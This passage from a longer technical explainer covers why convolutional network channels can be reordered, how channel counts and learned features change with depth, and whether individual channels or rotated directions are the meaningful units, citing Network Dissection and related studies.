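Consider a layer with 64 channels followed by three such blocks, each with 64 inner and 64 output channels. Without the skip connections, the channels in these seven layers could be put in $(64!)^7$ possible orders. With them, the three inner layers can still be ordered independently, but the other four must share one order, which leaves $(64!)^4$. Positive rescaling has the same restriction, because a factor applied to channel 17 of the input must also apply to channel 17 of every output in the stage. Where the number of channels changes, the skip connection usually contains a small convolution, whose weights can be rearranged so that the next stage can have a different order.

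In a residual stage, unlike in a plain stack, a channel number carries over from one block to the next. Channel 17 of a block's output is channel 17 of its input plus whatever the block adds, so the number refers to the same running total throughout the stage. The order in which the totals are numbered is still arbitrary.

The grouped convolutions of ResNeXt restrict the order differently, because each filter sums over only one group of channels. Suppose a layer's 64 channels feed a convolution with four groups of 16. If a single channel moved to another group, it would no longer reach the filters that use it. Channels can change places within their group, and whole groups can change places if the corresponding groups of outputs do the same. The number of possible orders falls from 64! to $(16!)^4\times4!$, or about $4.6\times10^{54}$. When every group contains a single channel, all 64! orders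 are possible again, but the convolution's outputs must follow the order of its inputs.

*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) gives one rule that covers all these cases. If we draw the network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight, the permutation symmetries are the renumberings of the nodes that preserve the pattern of connections. The input and output nodes have to stay in place, because swapping red with blue or "bird" with "car" generally changes the function.

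A few networks contain a step that uses the channel numbers. AlexNet's normalisation step divided each activation by a quantity computed from the channels with nearby numbers, so moving channel 5 next to channel 90 would have changed the step's output. Krizhevsky and colleagues fixed the order arbitrarily before training, but the filters then learned with those neighbours, so closeness in number could become meaningful. Other architectures order the channels deliberately, to try to give the index a meaning.

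### Pixels cannot be shuffled

The same freedom does not exist for positions. Suppose that a rearrangement $\tau$ moves the activation at each position $u$ to position $\tau(u)$, in the input and the output alike. To compensate, the layer would need a new filter with

$$\tilde w(\tau(u)-\tau(u'))=w(u-u')$$

for all pairs of positions that the original filter connects. This is possible only if $\tau$ turns equal offsets into equal offsets. Mirroring the whole image does so, and mirrored filters then give the mirrored output. An arbitrary shuffle separates neighbours by different distances in different parts of the image, and a single filter shared by all positions can't correct for that.

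A row of six pixels shows this. The filter with weights −1 and 1 turns the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, with a single non-zero response at the edge. Shuffling the pixels can produce the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A filter with any weights $a$ and $b$ turns this row into $b, a, b, a, b$, so no choice of weights produces exactly one non-zero response.

A channel can therefore move only as a whole map, and Deng and colleagues count the possible orderings of the channels but not of the individual activations.

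### Are these all the symmetries?

*A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. He considered fully connected networks, in which each neuron has a weight for every neuron of the previous layer, and pointed out that reordering the neurons in any hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged. Many networks of that time used the S-shaped function tanh instead of ReLU. Since $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh(t)$, reversing the sign of all a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. The 1993 paper *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* describes the mathematical group that these sign flips and permutations form. A hidden layer of ten tanh neurons has $10!\times2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings.

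The function a tanh network computes generally determines its weights, apart from these changes. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, and in 1994 Fefferman gave conditions under which it holds for deeper networks.

For ReLU networks, the answer depends on what counts as a symmetry. One option is to count only rules that work for every setting of the weights in a given architecture. Deng and colleagues prove that, under this definition, permutation and positive rescaling are the only symmetries of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two channels in every hidden layer. Their proof covers rules that are smooth in a strong sense, where the behaviour near one point determines the rule everywhere. Rotations, which would mix several channels into new ones, are not symmetries because ReLU acts on each channel separately.

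Individual networks can have additional freedom, called hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023). For example, if a neuron's activation is zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two neurons in adjacent layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5000 random weight settings for each of several small, fully connected architectures and estimated the number of independent ways that small weight changes could alter the function. A count at the theoretical maximum suggests that a network has no hidden symmetries. In networks of depth 4, the share that reached the maximum was 25% at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the shares for the same widths were 1%, 3% and 5%. These networks were untrained and tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence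 about trained image classifiers, but they make it unlikely that hidden symmetries are rare.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extend the theory to fully connected networks with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer. Every such architecture has a whole region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, and this region may be a small part of all the architecture's weight settings. They also construct a region where no neuron is superfluous but the weights can still vary in ways other than permutation and rescaling without changing the function.

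Networks with different numbers of layers can also compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

$$\rho(1-\rho(1-x))=\rho(x)-\rho(x-1)$$

Both sides limit $x$ to the range from 0 to 1, but the left side needs two hidden layers and the right side only one. Zhang and Bölcskei translate networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. They prove that, for inputs in that range and leaving aside degenerate networks, two networks compute the same function exactly when one formula can be turned into the other using the axioms of the logic. Permutation symmetry corresponds to one of the simplest axioms, the commutative law $x\oplus y=y\oplus x$.

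The open questions are thus about how much more redundancy ReLU networks have. Further symmetries would make the weights less certain, but they could not give the channels a natural order, because the channels could still be reordered without changing the network.

### What a channel number identifies

All orders of a layer's trained channels are equally likely, unless the architecture has a step that depends on the channel numbers, so training does not consistently put certain kinds of channel, such as edge detectors, at low numbers. Permutation symmetry alone does not guarantee this. It also depends on the usual way of starting a network, in which software draws the initial weights of all the filters in a layer at random from the same distribution. Every order of the same starting filters is therefore equally likely. Training then updates each weight by a rule that does not involve the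 channel's number, so if the starting filters were in a different order, training on the same images would produce the same channels in that order.

A channel number therefore identifies a channel only within one set of weights. "Channel 40 of layer 3" is a precise description if the reader has the same weights file. A network trained from a different random start also has a channel 40, but there is no reason to expect the two to correspond. Finding out which channels do correspond requires comparing what they respond to.

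In an ordinary convolutional network, a method that relies on adjacent channel numbers can't give a meaningful result. For example, averaging channels 5, 6 and 7 combines three channels that just happen to be stored together. The width of a peak in a plot of activations against the channel index $k$ also depends on this arbitrary order. To test a method for this error, one can reorder the channels, reorder the next layer's weights to match, and run the method again. If the conclusion changes, it depended on the storage order.

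The error causes problems for programs that take another network's weights as input, for instance to predict that network's accuracy. A program that reads the weights as one long list can give different predictions for two orders of the same network. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that such simple methods perform poorly. Their method, which gives the same answer for every order, did better on all their tasks. However, they tested it on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have learned functions in place of single weights.

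Reordering the channels does not change what each one responds to. If channel 7 becomes channel 52, it keeps its filter, its activations and its effect on the next layer. If it responded only to wheels, or to both wheels and faces, it still does.

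## Why do the number and content of channels change with depth?

Permutation symmetry holds for any number of channels, so it doesn't determine how many a layer should have. The designer chooses the number before training, and in most convolutional networks it grows as the grid of positions shrinks. Training then determines what the channels respond to, which also changes from the first layers to the last.

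### The sizes of ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. Its blocks form four stages, and the grid halves in height and width from each stage to the next. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the arrays have the following sizes.

| Output of | Positions | Channels | Total values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
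| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 1024 | 200,704 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 2048 | 100,352 |
| Global average pooling | 1 × 1 | 2048 | 2048 |

From stage 1 to stage 4, the number of positions falls 64-fold and the number of channels rises 8-fold, so the number of values falls 8-fold. Stage 1 has more than five times as many values as the image, and stage 4 has two-thirds as many as the image. One position in stage 4 corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. This patch has 1024 positions with three colour values each in the image, and one position with 2048 activations in stage 4.

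### Doubling the channels keeps the cost constant

Kaiming He and colleagues design networks with 3 × 3 filters so that layers with the same grid size have the same number of channels. When the grid halves in height and width, the number of channels doubles "so as to preserve the time complexity per layer".

A 3 × 3 layer with $C$ input channels and $C$ output channels has $9C^2$ weights, because each of its $C$ filters covers nine offsets in $C$ input channels. The network uses every weight once at each position, so on a grid of $H\times W$ positions the layer needs $9C^2HW$ multiplications. Halving both sides of the grid and doubling $C$ gives

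$$9(2C)^2\cdot\frac{H}{2}\cdot\frac{W}{2}=9C^2HW$$

Doubling the number of input and output channels quadruples the computation at each position, and halving the height and width leaves a quarter as many positions, so the computation per layer stays the same. The 3 × 3 layers of ResNet-50 follow this rule exactly.

| Stage | Grid | Channels in the 3 × 3 layers | Weights per layer | Multiplications per layer |
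|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 36,864 | 115,605,504 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 147,456 | 115,605,504 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 589,824 | 115,605,504 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 2,359,296 | 115,605,504 |

The first 3 × 3 layer of a stage can differ because it also changes the grid. The 3 × 3 layers have only a quarter as many channels as the stage outputs in the first table. In stage 1, for example, each block uses 1 × 1 filters to reduce 256 channels to 64, applies the 3 × 3 filters, and then expands the result back to 256 channels. A 3 × 3 layer on all 256 channels would need about 1.85 billion multiplications, nearly half of the 3.8 billion the whole network uses.

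Quadrupling the channels each time the height and width are halved would keep the total number of values constant, but each layer would need four times as much computation as a layer in the previous stage. Keeping the number of channels fixed would reduce the computation per layer to a quarter of that in the previous stage. The doubling rule comes from keeping the computation per layer constant and involves no assumption about what the channels represent.

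### Do the channels have to multiply?

*Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) describes an experiment on 500 randomly chosen networks, each with four stages and requiring nearly the same amount of computation. The researchers trained every network for ten passes through ImageNet and compared the distribution of errors. The good networks tended to widen from stage to stage. When they drew a new sample in which no stage could be narrower than the one before, the distribution of errors improved substantially. Networks with constant or decreasing widths did much worse.

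In the best networks, the width grew roughly linearly, by about 48 channels per block. A later analysis found that multiplying the width by about 2.5 between stages worked best, slightly more than the usual doubling. For a layer that connects all channels, this factor multiplies the computation by $2.5^2/4$, or about 1.56, from one stage to the next. Keeping the computation exactly constant across stages is therefore convenient but not optimal.

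The training runs were short, and all networks in a sample had a similar budget. The ranking of the design rules stayed the same when the researchers tested larger budgets, longer training, a fifth stage and other block types. The experiments still show only that widening is a good use of a fixed budget. A network with the same width and number of layers in each of its four stages would do about 75% of its computation in the first stage, where the grid is largest, and this may be one reason such networks did badly.

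Widening is useful in a network that shrinks its grid, because the extra channels help make up for the discarded positions, but image recognition in general doesn't require it. Standard vision transformers classify images well while keeping the same grid of tokens and the same number of values per token from the first layer to the last. They don't discard positions, so they have less need for extra channels.

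### Mallat's account of contraction and separation

The computation rule explains why a network can use more channels as its grid shrinks, but not how the extra channels help. Mallat proposes a mathematical explanation of how they help.

A classifier should give the same answer for many different images, such as photographs of the same bird in different places. Its layers should therefore reduce the differences between images of one class, which Mallat calls contraction. They must also keep images of different classes apart. If $\Phi_j(x)$ is layer $j$ for image $x$, separation means that

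$$\|\Phi_j(x)-\Phi_j(x')\|\ge\epsilon$$

for all pairs $x,x'$ from different classes, where $\epsilon$ is some fixed positive distance. The two aims conflict, because the simplest way to contract is to average neighbouring positions, and averaging also removes details that distinguish one class from another.

Extra channels can preserve detail that averaging would otherwise lose. For example, averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels in the striped row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, the same result as for a plain grey row in which every value is 0.5. A second channel can record the stripes by subtracting each pixel from the next one, with the last pixel followed by the first. For the striped row, this gives 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. Averaging these differences directly would give zero, but ReLU first turns them into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and their pairwise averages are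 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. For the grey row, the second channel is zero everywhere, so the two rows still differ after averaging.

The striped row started with eight positions and one channel and now has four positions and two channels. Before, only the arrangement of the values along $u$ distinguished the stripes from plain grey. Now the second channel distinguishes them at every position, and shifting the stripes by one pixel doesn't change that channel's averages. This is a small example of what Jacobsen and colleagues describe as the transfer of variation from the spatial index to the channel index. Without the non-linearity, the positive and negative differences would cancel.

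Mallat uses wavelets, small wave-shaped filters with different sizes and orientations, to make this transfer systematic. Repeated filtering and averaging can remove all positions. For a 256 × 256 image and eight orientations, his formula gives about 2048 numbers in place of 65,536 pixel values. Reconstructions from such numbers reproduced the look of several textures, but the reconstruction of a motorcycle lost patterns that matter for recognising it. Mallat lets channels combine because of such losses.

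A network can also contract along directions other than position. Mallat calls a transformation a local symmetry if small amounts of it leave an image's class unchanged. Small shifts are local symmetries, and small rotations often are too. If the first layer contains copies of one filter at evenly spaced angles, rotating the image rotates each map and moves its activations to the channel for the next angle. A later layer can then average over neighbouring angles and keep fewer of them, just as it does with positions. Mallat proposes that deeper layers do the same for more complicated changes, such as from one style of chair to another. Each contraction removes dimensions from the layer.

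More contraction makes it harder to separate images of different classes. Suppose that, at two neighbouring positions in one channel, one image produces the activations (4, 0) and another produces (0, 4). Averaging gives 2 for both images, which is useful if they belong to the same class and harmful if they do not. If the filters send the two patterns to separate channels, the averages are 2 and 0 for the first image and 0 and 2 for the second, so the images remain distinct even though averaging has removed the positions.

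Mallat calls these separate groups of channels fibres. Later layers reduce distances within a fibre but not between fibres. As contraction accumulates, more images from different classes come close to the minimum distance $\epsilon$, so the network needs more fibres to keep them apart. The size of a layer then depends on how many values subsampling removes within the fibres and how many the additional fibres add. On this account, the channels also become more specialised with depth, because each fibre responds strongly to particular patterns and is unaffected by a growing range of changes to them.

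Only parts of this account are theorems. For the simpler network with fixed wavelets and no mixing of channels, Mallat proved in 2012 that a small deformation of the image causes only a small change in the output. If the deformation moves the content at position $u$ by $d(u)$ and $x_d$ is the deformed image, then, leaving out a term with second derivatives,

$$\|\Phi(x_d)-\Phi(x)\|\le C\,m\Big(2^{-J}\max_u|d(u)|+\max_u|\nabla d(u)|\Big)\|x\|$$

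Here $2^J$ is the averaging width, $m$ is the number of wavelet filters applied in succession, and $C$ is a constant. The first term in the brackets measures how far the content moves compared with the averaging width, and the second measures how much the image stretches or bends.

Mallat also proves that, in a network that combines channels, if each layer adds new symmetries to those of the previous layer in a certain orderly way, the layer's operation must be a convolution over the earlier symmetries as well as over positions. Ordinary convolutional networks meet this condition for shifts of the image but need not meet it for other symmetries. No theorem shows that training produces fibres in such a network, or that the number of channels must grow by a particular factor. Mallat describes the groups and fibres as a "mathematical ghost" behind the filters, which training adjusts directly,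 and calls the whole "only a framework".

### From edges to objects

If the account is roughly right, deep channels should respond to more specific patterns and tolerate more variation in them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) provided early evidence for this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, using a modified AlexNet with five convolutional layers. For each channel in a sample from layers 2 to 5, they found the nine strongest activations over the ImageNet validation images and traced each one back to the parts of the image that caused it.

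Their method keeps one activation and sets every other activation in the layer to zero. It then undoes the network's steps in reverse order. To undo max pooling, it puts each window's largest value back in its original position, which it recorded during the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero and applies flipped copies of the learned filters. Repeating these steps down to the pixels gives a picture of the structure that produced the activation.

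Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had channels for textures, such as meshes, and for text. Channels in layer 4 responded to patterns more specific to particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs. Some channels in layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in very different poses. The reconstruction for another layer-5 channel showed that it responded to the grass in the background of image patches that had seemed to have little in common.

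Zeiler and Fergus checked the reconstructions by moving a grey square over test images and recording the activity of a layer-5 channel. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the reconstruction. This supports the idea that the reconstruction shows what strongly activates the channel, but nine images per channel reveal little about its weaker responses.

Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, enlarged and rotated five images. Small changes had a dramatic effect on the first layer but a much smaller one on the top layers. The class scores were stable under shifts and changes of size but usually not under rotation. In another test, the researchers covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In layer 5, the score was 0.067 for the right eye and 0.107 for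 random parts. In layer 7, the scores were 0.069 and 0.073. Layer 5 thus responded similarly to corresponding eyes, but the advantage over random parts had nearly disappeared by layer 7. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may distinguish between breeds.

What a layer responds to also depends on the network's design. In the original AlexNet, the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and the large stride of 4 caused aliasing in the second layer. Using smaller filters and a stride of 2 made the first-layer filters more distinct and improved classification. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

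### A catalogue of early channels

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a catalogue of all 1056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier developed at Google. For each channel, they examined synthetic images and photographs that activate it strongly, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after it. They studied some channels in detail and many for only a few minutes. They grouped the channels into families by hand and described some of these families as no more than convenient categories.

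| Layer | Examples of what its channels respond to |
|---|---|
| 1 | edges in one orientation, contrasts between two colours |
| 2 | edges regardless of exact position or which side is dark |
| 3 | lines, corners, tiny curves |
| 4 | longer curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 5 | object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, simple heads |

Most channels in layer 1 belong to two families, edge filters and colour contrasts, while layer 5 has many families. About a quarter of the channels in layer 3 are line detectors. By layer 5, many channels are hard to describe. Some seem to be a step towards detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. A channel that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

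The content of channels changes with depth because each layer's weights combine channels from the previous layer. A layer 2 channel can respond to an edge whichever side is dark because it adds together first-layer channels that detect edges with opposite sides dark. A layer 4 channel for small circles combines layer 3 curve channels, with weights that match each curve to its place on the circle. A pattern that would be difficult to detect directly from pixels may therefore need only a few weights to detect from the previous layer's channels.

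### Evidence from newer networks

Two studies found the same broad progression with other methods. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) generated images that strongly activate individual channels of MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Images for the early layers showed edges and fine textures, those for the middle layers showed honeycombs, checkerboards and spirals, and those for the late layers showed patterns that resembled objects. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) displayed 16 channels from each of eight layers in a network that classifies scans of the retina. The early maps showed edges and the boundaries between retinal layers, while the last two network layers had sparse activations. Both studies rely on people looking at pictures, and the second covers one small network, so they make the evidence more varied but not more precise.

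Researchers can compare two networks by counting the neurons (in a convolutional layer, the channels) that respond to each concept. Network Dissection, an older method, needed large sets of hand-annotated images for such counts. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated the labeling in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They collected the images that most strongly activate each neuron and cropped them to the relevant part. They then passed the crops through CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and averaged the results over about 30 crops per neuron. Each neuron received the label closest to its average, or no label if none was close enough.

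The progression from colours to objects also occurs in networks that don't widen with depth. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) looked at the five images that most strongly activate each neuron in several vision transformers and used a program to score their visual complexity. Average complexity rose with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again at the end. A standard vision transformer has the same number of values per token in every layer, so this shift can't be a side effect of having more channels. Convolutional networks have an additional reason to detect objects late, because their early receptive fields are too small to contain most objects, whereas a transformer could in principle combine distant patches from the first layer.

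The training task affects how far the progression goes. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) sorted images into categories by simple properties, such as warm or cool colours and the complexity of the texture. It then checked each image's neighbours, the images that a layer represented as similar to it. In the early layers of every model tested, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt, more than 48% of an image's neighbours shared its category. In the late layers of ConvNeXt, the neighbours showed similar content against varied backgrounds, including logs and wooden floorboards. DINOv2 and iGPT, a model trained to predict pixels, stayed sensitive to the simple properties until late layers, and many of the neighbours in these models shared a grassy background. Neither model learned from class labels, which may be why they kept more information about colour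 and texture. The test compares whole layers, so it doesn't show how this information is distributed over channels.

### Why early channels form families

An edge can have any orientation, and a filter that detects vertical edges won't detect horizontal ones. A convolutional network shares weights across positions but not across angles, so it has to learn a separate filter for each range of orientations. The resulting channels are approximately rotated copies of one another.

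Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe such families in InceptionV1. One consists of ten curve detectors at different angles. If the angles are evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees around a position moves the activations there from each detector to the next. The angle therefore acts as a coordinate within the family, much as $u$ does on the grid. The researchers tested this by rotating images that activated one curve detector and checking that the others responded in turn. The agreement is approximate, and some other families are missing rotated copies.

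Fully connected networks support the explanation. They don't share weights across positions, and when trained on images, they learn copies of the same edge filter at many positions and angles. Convolution makes the copies at different positions unnecessary, but the copies at different angles, sizes and hues remain.

Colour produces families of channels in the same way. Some channels respond to one hue surrounded by the opposite hue, and variants for different hues occur as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Channels that respond to a contrast between two colours vary in both hue and orientation. Hue and orientation are connected here, because rotating such a pattern by 180 degrees swaps its colours.

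The channels within a family can be put in order, such as by angle, but their channel numbers don't follow that order. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen channels in the fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, each in a particular direction. In the sixth layer, four larger detectors of this type are channels 245, 93, 392 and 301. Researchers can arrange them by angle only after finding out what each one responds to.

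In the middle layers, Olah and colleagues found fewer rotated copies and more mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right. A likely reason is that dogs in the training photographs face both ways but are rarely upside down, so detectors for dogs at every angle would have little use. Edges and curves, however, occur at every angle even in upright scenes.

The network also combines members of a family into channels that no longer depend on the coordinate that distinguished those members, such as orientation. One channel adds detectors for dog heads facing left and right, so it responds to both. Other channels combine rotated colour contrasts to detect a spot of colour, and respond the same way however the image is turned. Mallat proposes this kind of contraction, although the circuits show it only for particular families.

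Late channels differ mainly in what they detect, such as keyboards or dogs, and no simple transformation of the image turns one of these objects into the other. Some late channels still form small groups, such as detectors for dog heads with short and long snouts or similar detectors for people and dogs, but the members of a group aren't evenly spaced along a known scale. Ten curve detectors have an obvious order by angle, whereas detectors for different kinds of dog could be ordered by snout length, coat colour or ear shape, each giving a different sequence.

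## Is a single channel the right unit, or would another direction do as well?

In a layer with 256 channels, the activations at one position form a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per channel. Renumbering the channels only reorders the axes, while a rotation replaces each axis with a weighted combination of all the channels. A rotation keeps every distance between points, so it loses no information. If the rotated axes were as meaningful as the original ones, there would be no reason to study channel 40 rather than any other direction.

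### Rotation and ReLU

Suppose that two channels have the values $x=(1,-1)$ at some position, before ReLU. A rotation by 45 degrees multiplies $x$ by

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If two channels have the values $x=(1,-1)$ and $R$ rotates them by 45° counterclockwise, rotating first gives $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, and rotating this gives $(0.71,0.71)$. So $\rho(Rx)\neq R\rho(x)$, where $\rho$ is ReLU. The next layer's weights can compensate for a reordering of the channels, but they generally can't compensate for a rotation applied before ReLU.

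ReLU can also make training favor the channel axes. Suppose a layer with two channels has to represent wheels and faces. If each has its own channel, ReLU leaves both values unchanged. If instead a wheel produces $(0.71,0.71)$ and a face produces $(0.71,-0.71)$, the directions are still perpendicular, but ReLU turns the face into $(0.71,0)$. A wheel and a face, each at half strength, also add up to $(0.71,0)$, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases.

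*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, calls a basis privileged if something about the network encourages features to align with its axes. The features need not align, however. For example, a layer that represents more features than it has channels can't give each feature its own axis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats the channel axes as one case of a more general idea, in which the activation function determines the special directions. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so its special directions are the channel axes.

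### Layers without this protection

If no non-linearity lies between two layers, the axes between them are arbitrary. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a network that multiplies its input by two matrices. For any rotation $O$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x$$

The second layer undoes the rotation exactly, so a single coordinate between the layers could represent almost anything. Word embeddings, which encode words as lists of numbers, are an example of a space without a privileged basis. Researchers study them by constructing directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", and don't expect individual coordinates to have meanings of their own.

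Some convolutional networks have layers whose channels can be rotated into other directions without changing the network's output. MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, has linear bottlenecks, which reduce the data to a few channels and apply no ReLU before the next convolution. That convolution uses 1 × 1 filters over all the channels, so its weights can absorb a rotation. Batch normalisation complicates this during training because it rescales each channel separately, but in the finished network it applies only a fixed scale and offset to each channel, which the neighbouring weights can also absorb.

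The sums carried by skip connections have privileged channel axes in some designs but not in others. In the original ResNet, the axes are privileged because a ReLU follows each addition. In a transformer, no such step follows the additions, and the blocks mostly apply linear maps to the running sum (the residual stream), so the whole stream could be rotated if all the blocks' weights changed to match. ConvNeXt has a similar running sum, but each block begins by applying a different spatial filter to each channel, which a rotation would disturb.

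A residual stream can have special axes even when nothing in the architecture obviously favors them. Brown and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that a few individual coordinates in large language models have exceptionally large values, though they also cite a 2023 experiment in which transformers learned successfully with a rotation-invariant residual stream.

### Random directions that look meaningful

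The first well-known comparison favoured directions over channels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the test images that most strongly activate a unit, which in a convolutional layer means a channel. They then repeated the search with random combinations of units. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$, the search finds

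$$x'=\arg\max_{x}\,\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$$

where $v$ picks out one unit in the first case and is a random direction in the second. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of the activations, with the entries of $v$ as weights.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for a random direction were mostly 5s, which Szegedy and colleagues described as having a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. In AlexNet, the groups of photographs again seemed meaningful for both units and random directions. They concluded that the semantic information in high layers lies in the space as a whole, and that single units are no better for inspecting it than random directions. They judged small groups of images by eye, without a score that could have revealed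 a difference in degree.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced such a score in *Network Dissection* (2017). They combined several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, with 1197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept, so researchers can test whether a channel is active in the right places.

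For each channel $k$, the method collects the activations at all positions in all images and finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. It then enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks the region $M_k$ where the map reaches the threshold. If $L_c$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

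The numerator counts the pixels that belong to both regions, and the denominator counts those that belong to at least one. Both sums run over all images with labels of the same category as $c$. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if this "intersection over union" exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, the channel is assigned the one with the highest score. A layer's interpretability is measured by the number of different concepts its channels detect.

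A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two 1000-pixel regions pass it if they share only 77 pixels. But the 0.5% rule makes high scores impossible for common concepts. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a marked region covering 0.5% can score at most 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They also compared the automatic labels with people's descriptions. Raters described the image patches that most strongly activated each channel of an AlexNet trained to recognise types of places, and other raters checked the descriptions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account, gives the results by type of concept. The last column of the table shows how often raters accepted the automatic label for a channel whose human description had passed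 the check.

| Convolutional layer | Channels with a confirmed description | Colour or texture | Object | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

By these counts, people could describe about three-quarters of the channels in layer 5. But Szegedy and colleagues had found that people could describe random directions as well, so the counts don't show that channels are better than other directions.

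To compare channels with other directions, Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of layer 5 at random and scored the new axes the same way. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%. They also rotated the axes gradually, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ of the full rotation $Q$, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation). The count fell as the rotation increased. Full rotation also reduced the count in ten repetitions with networks trained on another set of places and on ImageNet.

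The rotation preserved the information that the classifier needed. In the longer account, the researchers retrained the later layers of an AlexNet twice, once on the original activations after layer 5 and once on a rotated copy. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones. How well a layer supports classification is therefore separate from how well its axes match named concepts.

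### Why the two studies disagree

A few top images are weak evidence about what a direction represents. Images with extreme values of the same weighted sum often have similar activations in many channels, so they tend to look alike even if the direction is random. Network Dissection uses every position above the threshold in the whole collection, including many where the response is less extreme. In the longer account, the best head detector after rotation had top images that looked highly consistent, but it overlapped less with labelled heads across the collection than the best single channel did.

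The studies also use different criteria for what is meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues could recognise any shared pattern, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, while Network Dissection counts only matches to the 1197 concepts in its list. A random direction that responds consistently to something without a label therefore doesn't count. The 80% fall shows that channels match these human concepts much better than random directions do, but random directions may still be meaningful in other ways.

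### Rotating before ReLU

The retraining test in Network Dissection rotated activations that had already passed through ReLU, so the next layer's weights could undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues tested the harder case by rotating a layer's values before ReLU. They used a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They rotated and froze the first layer, retrained every layer above it, then repeated this for each later layer in turn.

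Retraining didn't recover the lost accuracy. The error rose about as much as it did when the same layers had random, untrained weights, and rotating later layers raised it more. Rotating one layer at a time also clearly raised the error, especially deep in the network. The trained filters thus depend on where ReLU cuts off each channel's values, which supports the argument from the example with two channels.

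The test is severe because the rotated filters are frozen and can't adapt to their new axes. The result also doesn't mean that only one set of axes works, since Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts did not converge to the same channels.

### Does removing one channel matter?

A channel could match a concept that people recognise and still be unimportant to the network. Ablation tests this by removing a channel, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs.

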